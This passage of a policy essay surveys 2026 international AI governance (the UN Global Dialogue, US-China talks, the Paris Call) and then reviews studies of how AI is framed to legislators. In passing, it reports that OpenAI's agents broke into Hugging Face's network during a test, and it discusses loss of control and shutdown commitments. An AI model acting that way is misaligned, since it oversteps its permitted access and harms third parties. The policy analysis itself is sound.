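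Like other specialist communities, the network kept working on its subject after leaders had turned to other issues. It can tell ministers what a model can do only if they ask.

### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. All UN members can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share lessons so that AI can help achieve the UN's development goals and close "the digital divides between and within countries". The mandate does not mention severe harm. Safety is one of the agreed themes, but the UN lists it under the same heading as making different countries' rules compatible.

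Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN's news service had introduced the meeting by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm", a phrase quoted in the headline of Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Speakers raised many other harms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for worldwide controls and warned about "killer robots", according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. He also called for children's safety to be a priority, and Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance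 system* (2026).

The governments did not negotiate a declaration. The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary with four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
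- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

At the same meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, presented a preliminary report written in three months. The panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The co-chairs' four points don't include that warning, perhaps because nobody had to respond to it. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the sessions on safety, complain that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks "with no structured way to talk to one another". They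 want a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before it meets again, and they want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Two years earlier, ministers at Seoul had planned to draft such thresholds.

The emphasis on access is compatible with concern for safety. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, told the Geneva meeting that one of the least-discussed AI divides is "the lack of oversight capacity", according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel from Shanghai, similarly told delegates that countries of the Global South lack the means to assess models, audit their security and take part in setting standards, according to the Chinese news report *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026). He added that China was helping to fill the gap through the UN. A government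 that cannot test a model has to rely on what its developer or a larger power says about it. Training and equipping testers would serve the development goals and also help to catch dangerous models.

On 23 September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks. As with climate change, a veto could block any order from the Council, and two of the countries that hold one, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers.

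### Trump and Xi

Biden and Xi Jinping had discussed AI several times. They agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials held talks in Geneva. Donald Trump at first let this dialogue lapse along with most of Biden's AI diplomacy, but he raised AI again when Xi visited Washington on 24 September 2026.

The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders would now use that name, while the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that quotes both texts. The two sides agreed on the rest despite their disagreement over the name, so in this case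 the label seems to have mattered more to the American president than to the result.

Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is partly apt, because each side fears that the other will misread an accident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American state, and a quick message could prevent a dangerous response. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

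Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a wider agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This agenda covers loss of control, which Xi had also mentioned in Washington when he said AI must always remain "under human control".

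Neither government has offered to restrain its own developers in the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That request is an obstacle to Britain's plan to seek an agreement there in 2027. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

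### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Twenty-one months earlier, France had hosted the summit where frontier risks almost disappeared from the leaders' statement. The Paris Call uses "risk" 12 times and "frontier" six times, while the summit statement uses "risk" once and never uses "frontier". The Paris Call is no less friendly to business. Its opening sentences call reliable AI an unprecedented driver of progress, and its signatories present safety as the foundation for adoption.

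The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. On the day of the declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada posted a version with six governments and ten companies, and noted that the text was open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer included. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although Bessent took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

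Like the ministers at Seoul, the signatories warned of misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that grow too autonomous or escape control. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to share information about serious incidents. Policymakers said they would give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

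The words "internal use" matter because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a stage that the EU's AI Act may not cover. The companies have now accepted in principle that their duties start before a model goes on sale. But the promise is voluntary, and the Paris Call is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments in two ways. It has no deadline, and the companies did not promise to define a level of risk at which development must stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments have joined it.

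Governments and companies also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could require a good deal in the EU, which has the Code of Practice, but much less in Britain, which has no law on frontier models, and at the US federal level, where the comparable standards are voluntary.

### The secretary-general's deadline

On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). In July he had listed safety alongside human rights, capacity and transparency, but had set no deadline. The Paris signatories had not set one either.

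A secretary-general can propose such a thing but cannot make governments negotiate it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to press for it in the eleven months that remain. The obvious place to start is the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. However, the General Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion and would have to give it, or another body, a mandate to write rules. The Assembly could probably find a majority for that. The United States would probably vote against it, given what Kratsios has said, and an Assembly resolution would not bind the United States anyway.

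### Who attends and what they can require

| Venue | Members | Risks its texts stress | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 2023 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Biological threats, cybersecurity, self-copying models | Voluntary code of conduct |
| G7, 2025 | The same | Strained power grids, exclusion from the technology | Plans for wider adoption |
| Network of institutes | Government testing bodies | Whatever its members test for | Joint tests and shared methods |
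| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | All UN members | Digital divides, human rights, harm to children | Co-chairs' summary |
| US-China talks, 2026 | Two governments | "Incidents", undefined | Dialogue and alert channel |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Voluntary promises on testing, shutdown and reporting |

In 2026, the larger a venue's membership, the less its texts dealt with frontier risks. The best evidence comes from two Paris texts with the same host but different subjects. Nine countries signed the text on frontier models. On 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, Macron presented a declaration on protecting children from AI, and dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

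Chatbots and fake images put children at risk in every country, any government can act on that, and few voters would object. A promise about frontier models has little practical effect in a country without developers, and may cause a country with them to fall behind a rival. An agreement's subject may therefore determine its membership at least as much as the reverse. National wealth does not explain who joins, since Sierra Leone signed the frontier text and Germany and Italy are not listed as signatories.

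None of the results in the table binds anyone. The governments most willing to write about frontier risks have the least power over them, since only four of the nine Paris signatories (France, Britain, Canada and Japan) have notable developers. The United States and China could regulate nearly all other developers under their own laws, without a treaty, and they have agreed with each other to talk and to send warnings. A company can avoid the Paris promises by declining to sign, as Google and Meta did, but it cannot opt out of the EU's AI Act in the same way.

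### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that governments may not make fast progress on global rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. This is a more careful claim than the common view among people who work on AI governance, which is that governments will agree on international rules only after a disaster. The paper came out in March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the rest of the year is a fair but partial test of its claim.

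Governments have made some international rules on AI without a crisis. The EU passed the AI Act, which binds 27 countries. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, and the Biden administration signed it after seeking exemptions for private companies. The Seoul commitments also came without a crisis. These examples refute the simple claim that nothing is possible until disaster strikes, but not the think tank's more careful version, because none of them was both global and quick.

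There was plenty of alarm about AI in 2026. At a discussion in Washington on 11 September, Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, read out headlines from the previous couple of weeks. They reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of extinction, that Anthropic had found Iran using its model to target American warships, and that a senator was pressing OpenAI about Hugging Face. The Security Council briefing, the US-China channel, the Paris Call and Guterres's deadline all came within about ten weeks. The alarm put frontier risks back on the agenda of nearly every venue that had dropped them, but none of those venues produced a binding rule.

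Those who believe that only a crisis will produce a treaty can reply that 2026 was not bad enough. The break-ins did far less damage than ministers had imagined at Bletchley, so the consequences of inaction did not yet look unbearable. That may be right, but the same reply would fit any year without a treaty, so it can't be tested until the disaster has happened.

The nuclear industry is a better comparison. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of accidents whose radiation may cross a border. The accident made an agreement urgent, and governments could reach one quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had members, staff and a meeting place, and had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting the year before that served as a draft.

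Governments already have some draft rules for AI in the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, both of which the Paris signatories cited as groundwork. The network of institutes has some of the staff needed. Governments still lack a body with the authority to receive reports and an agreed definition of what should be reported. The White House fact sheet on the agreement with China did not define an incident. The Paris signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

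## Experiments and document counts on how AI is framed to officials

Governments' language about AI rarely changes on its own. A new minister may arrive, companies may promise investment or AI agents may break into a platform at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the words mattered. An experiment can isolate their effect by randomly giving officials different descriptions of AI and recording what they do. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, did this with American state legislators. Other researchers have counted frames in documents, speeches and hearings, which shows what officials wrote and said but gives little evidence of why.

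### An experiment with 7,300 legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021. Working with a non-partisan think tank on AI, the Schiffs sent each of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to a webinar on AI that December. Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. Some stressed economic and geopolitical consequences, and others social and ethical ones. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The Schiffs counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar,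 or attended it.

The stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control group, and neutral information raised it just as much. The economic frame did no better than the ethical one among legislators of either party. This surprised the Schiffs, because policymakers mostly talk about AI as innovation. Conditions were good for finding a difference, since most state legislators in 2021 were new to the subject, while participants in the climate experiments had probably heard the arguments before.

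The 30 per cent increase is relative, and the Schiffs' account does not give the rate in the control group. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of legislators would have engaged with the basic email. If every legislator had received it, about 365 offices would have engaged. A 30 per cent increase would raise the rate to 6.5 per cent, or about 475 offices. The story would have gained about 110 offices nationwide, roughly two per state, while more than 6,800 would not have engaged. At an assumed starting rate of 10 per cent, the gain would be about 220.

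The tie between the two frames makes a large advantage for either one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Suppose also that a third of the legislators, about 2,430, saw each frame. If 6.5 per cent of them engaged, that would be about 158 offices per frame. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 34 offices between two groups of that size, so an economic frame that worked a fifth better than the ethical one could have gone undetected.

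Clicking on a link also commits a legislator to much less than holding a hearing or voting for a bill. In Schiff's research on social media and Congress, by contrast, the economic side of AI did have the advantage. Both results can be right, because an email takes only a minute, and a legislator may be equally curious about a wrongful arrest and about China. Deciding what to raise in Congress means choosing among many subjects, and the economic ones may win there. Neither frame in the experiment dealt with frontier risks, since the ethical one concerned harms like Williams's arrest.

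Legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law. First impressions may therefore matter most where nobody has settled what kind of problem AI is. The agreement between the parties may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Schiff and his co-authors, draws on a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to study how partisanship develops on an issue that had looked bipartisan.

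### American federal documents before ChatGPT

If legislators are about as curious about harm as about growth, something else must explain the emphasis on growth in government documents. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) looked for an explanation in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key strategic papers on AI. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs in about 2,300 pages for problems, solutions, events and frames.

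Schiff's results depend heavily on how frames are counted. Of the 63 documents, 59 mentioned innovation, 57 mentioned ethics and 37 mentioned geopolitics. But innovation was the most used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Officials tended to put ethics in introductions and mission statements and say less about it in their proposals. Counting mentions hides this difference in emphasis, and the count of words in the summit declarations had a similar weakness.

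The most common "problem" in these documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. The four most common solutions made up 53 per cent of those proposed: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training skilled workers. Nearly 96 per cent of the events officials cited concerned subjects like technical advances and foreign competition, and hardly any were scandals or accidents. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other well-known scientists and entrepreneurs had already warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but the documents barely reflect their concerns.

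Officials also used ethics to argue for growth. In a 2020 paper on explaining AI decisions, the Commerce Department noted that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". Peter Kyle made much the same argument when he renamed the British institute five years later. The idea that safety matters because it helps people adopt AI therefore predates the 2025 opportunity agenda, and an official who uses it has not necessarily changed policy.

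Schiff suggests several reasons why concern about ethics seldom became a proposal. Some remedies, such as reducing inequality, went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Others lacked a technical method, whereas engineers had some idea of how to protect privacy. Agencies also interpreted broad ethical goals through their existing duties, so the road safety agency had an obvious job on self-driving cars but none on inequality. This last explanation fits the Stern Review, which reframed climate change in a way that gave British Treasury officials work to do.

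Schiff coded everything himself, so his judgments can't be compared with a second reader's. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, so the sample leaves out hearings and lobbying. The government also chose the list, and officials asked to pick their key AI papers may well leave out the pessimistic ones.

### German debates before ChatGPT

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, covered more kinds of speaker. They coded 6,421 statements about AI by German parties, ministries, companies, interest groups and scientists. The statements date from November 2017 to November 2019, the year before and the year after Germany adopted its national AI strategy. Of these, 3,762 came from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliament and 578 from a random sample of newspaper articles.

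The researchers used discourse network analysis, which links an organisation to a policy subject whenever the organisation connects AI with that subject, and looked for the strongest links. Most speakers defined AI as technology policy and connected it with government operations, international cooperation and the economy. Consumer protection, labour and education came up less. Members of parliament talked about civil rights, labour and education more than speakers in the newspapers did.

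Ministries mostly stayed within their own fields. The health ministry talked only about health, the transport ministry only about transport, and the justice ministry mostly about civil rights. The chancellery and the labour and economics ministries linked AI to several subjects. The ruling coalition had chosen to let each ministry handle its own part, while the opposition Liberals and Greens wanted a digital ministry. When responsibility is divided this way, a risk that belongs to no ministry has nobody responsible for raising it unless the head of government takes it up or sets up a new body, as Britain did in 2023.

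Lemke and colleagues' coding scheme records the subject of a statement but not its tone, so a boast about AI research and a warning about it both count as technology policy. The scheme also has no separate category for frontier risks. They conclude that speakers cared more about innovation than about civil rights, which is plausible, but their codes cannot show whether the speakers were hopeful or worried.

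Both studies end before most governments took any interest in frontier models, but they provide a useful baseline. Officials in the United States and Germany already described AI mainly as a matter of innovation several years before the Bletchley summit, so the change of language in 2025 was partly a return to earlier language.

### Parliaments, hearings and strategies since 2023

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is the largest recent count, covering 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched the speeches for AI in many languages and had a language model classify the 19,411 candidate speeches. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8 per cent of the 538 speeches they both classified.

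AI's share of all speeches in these parliaments rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches about AI and work therefore grew from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speeches, and other AI speeches from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent. Work accounts for about three fifths of the growth in AI's share, and the remaining two fifths covers every other AI subject, including frontier risks, deepfakes and data centres.

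Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 per cent were to support and invest in the technology, 21.8 per cent were to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 per cent were for training, and 2.3 per cent were to compensate people who lose out. Parties on the right, including the radical right, mostly described AI as an opportunity, while radical left parties mostly described it as a threat.

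Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to present AI as an opportunity, even after allowing for party family, country and year. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office causes the difference. The British Labour Party fits the pattern, since it promised a binding law in opposition and published an opportunities plan in office. A governing party has to answer for growth and investment, so its ministers may adopt the opportunity frame because of their job rather than because anyone persuaded them. The frame would then be more a result of holding office than a cause of policy.

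Broader counts show growing attention to AI, but not how it was framed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual collection of data from Stanford University, found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The 2026 edition counts 102 witnesses on AI in US congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry supplied 37 per cent of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, and universities 15 per cent. An industry witness may oppose rules, ask for them or, like Anthropic's leaders, publicise a danger, so the witnesses' affiliations don't show which frame Congress heard.

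*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a close reading of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, when the safety frame was strong. Even then, Sam Altman of OpenAI talked about curing cancer, Senator Richard Blumenthal said AI could help stop climate change, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about loss of control, estimated AI's cash value at $14 quadrillion or more. The paper argues that company witnesses called AI inevitable, yet so fragile that it could survive only light regulation. It also treats AI's new capabilities as unproven hype, a premise that the hacking incidents of 2026 have badly weakened.

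State committees set up to advise on AI also wrote more about benefits than about risks. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 83 per cent of them discussed benefits for government services and 58 per cent discussed risks. For health the figures were 63 and 47 per cent, and for agriculture none mentioned a risk. The risks the committees raised included leaks of personal data, overreliance on AI and lost jobs. African national strategies are similar. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) reports that every country in its sample presented AI as a tool for development, and that attention to safety was uneven and focused mostly on near-term risks. Nigeria linked AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to be the continent's hub.

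These proportions are limited evidence of governments' priorities. Governments commission strategies and committee reports largely to find out what they can do with AI, so these documents would probably cover benefits more than risks even in a country that took the dangers very seriously. Comparing the same kind of document from the same government before and after a reframing would be much better evidence than comparing pages on benefits with pages on risks in a single year.

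### Whether one danger crowds out another

Shares of a total must add up to 100%, so one subject's share can rise only if another's falls, but people's concern may not work that way. Some critics of the safety frame argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. This argument and the opposite worry, about the opportunity frame, both assume that attention to one subject reduces attention to another.

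Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

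Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the clearest sign of distraction. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and the difference had disappeared in June. In every group in the June experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

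This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about governments, because participants can rate every danger highly, while ministers have limited time and institutes have limited staff. Each experiment also tested a few minutes of reading, whereas officials hear the same frame for months.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses examples to argue that talk of extinction does not distract legislators from more immediate harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, which suggests that talk of extinction had not distracted him. Joe Biden's executive order dealt with both kinds of harm. These examples show that governments can attend to both, but in Britain bias did receive less attention under the safety frame. Crowding out may be rare in legislatures,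 which can pass another bill, and more common in small agencies, which have to decide what their testers will work on next.

### How attention jumps at leaders' meetings

Leaders' meetings have the least room on their agendas. The European Council, the regular meeting of the EU's national leaders, has a record long enough to test for punctuations, which are sudden, large shifts in attention. The AI summits do not. Petya Alexandrova, Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans sorted about 40,000 statements from the conclusions issued after the Council's meetings from 1975 to 2010 into 21 subjects, then measured how each subject's share of the text changed from one year to the next.

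In a quarter of cases, a subject's share of the European Council's conclusions fell by nearly half or more within a year, and in another quarter it grew by two thirds or more. Most of the smaller subjects disappeared from the conclusions several times. The researchers measured the pattern with L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to a few extreme years. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and was 0.33 for the European Council, about the same as for hearings in the US Congress. Foreign affairs, the economy and the EU's own institutions took up nearly half the space over the whole period, and when their share grew, less was left for the other subjects.

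The percentages exaggerate changes in subjects that get little space. A subject that goes from one sentence to six has grown by 500 per cent, while none can lose more than 100. The coding also ignores tone, as in the German study. Even so, the results suggest that the near disappearance of "risk" between the Seoul and Paris AI summits is less unusual than it looks, because subjects drop out of leaders' texts quite often, for reasons as ordinary as a new host or a foreign crisis.

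Alexandrova and her colleagues add that when a subject disappears from leaders' agenda, work on it may have increased, because leaders drop a matter once they have passed it to other institutions. In the EU, the Commission and the councils of ministers can take over such work, but the AI summits had nobody to take over the risk thresholds.

European leaders also learned to return to unfinished business, a routine the AI summits lack. According to the Comparative Agendas Project, a research network, a later article by Carammia, Timmermans and Sebastiaan Princen found that the European Council's subjects changed little between 1975 and 2011, but that it moved markedly towards routine monitoring.

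### Staff time and spending

The experiments measured clicks and opinions and the counts covered only texts, so none of these studies measures whether a new name changes what an organisation's staff do or how it spends its money.

The British and American institutes received new instructions when they changed their names. If their testers later spent more time on hacking, the instructions would explain it at least as well as the word "security". Separating the two effects would take records of staff hours and spending by subject, from before and after the change, for renamed institutes and for others that kept their names. Researchers could use job advertisements and published evaluations instead, but the American centre has stopped publishing its reports, so it would appear inactive even if its work had continued.

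Donald Trump's "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026 comes closer to a pure change of name, because it left the legal definition unchanged. Comparing agencies' budgets before and after the order might show whether the grander term attracted money. But Trump also announced the accord and the task force within a week of the order, so even here it would be hard to separate the effect of the name from everything else.
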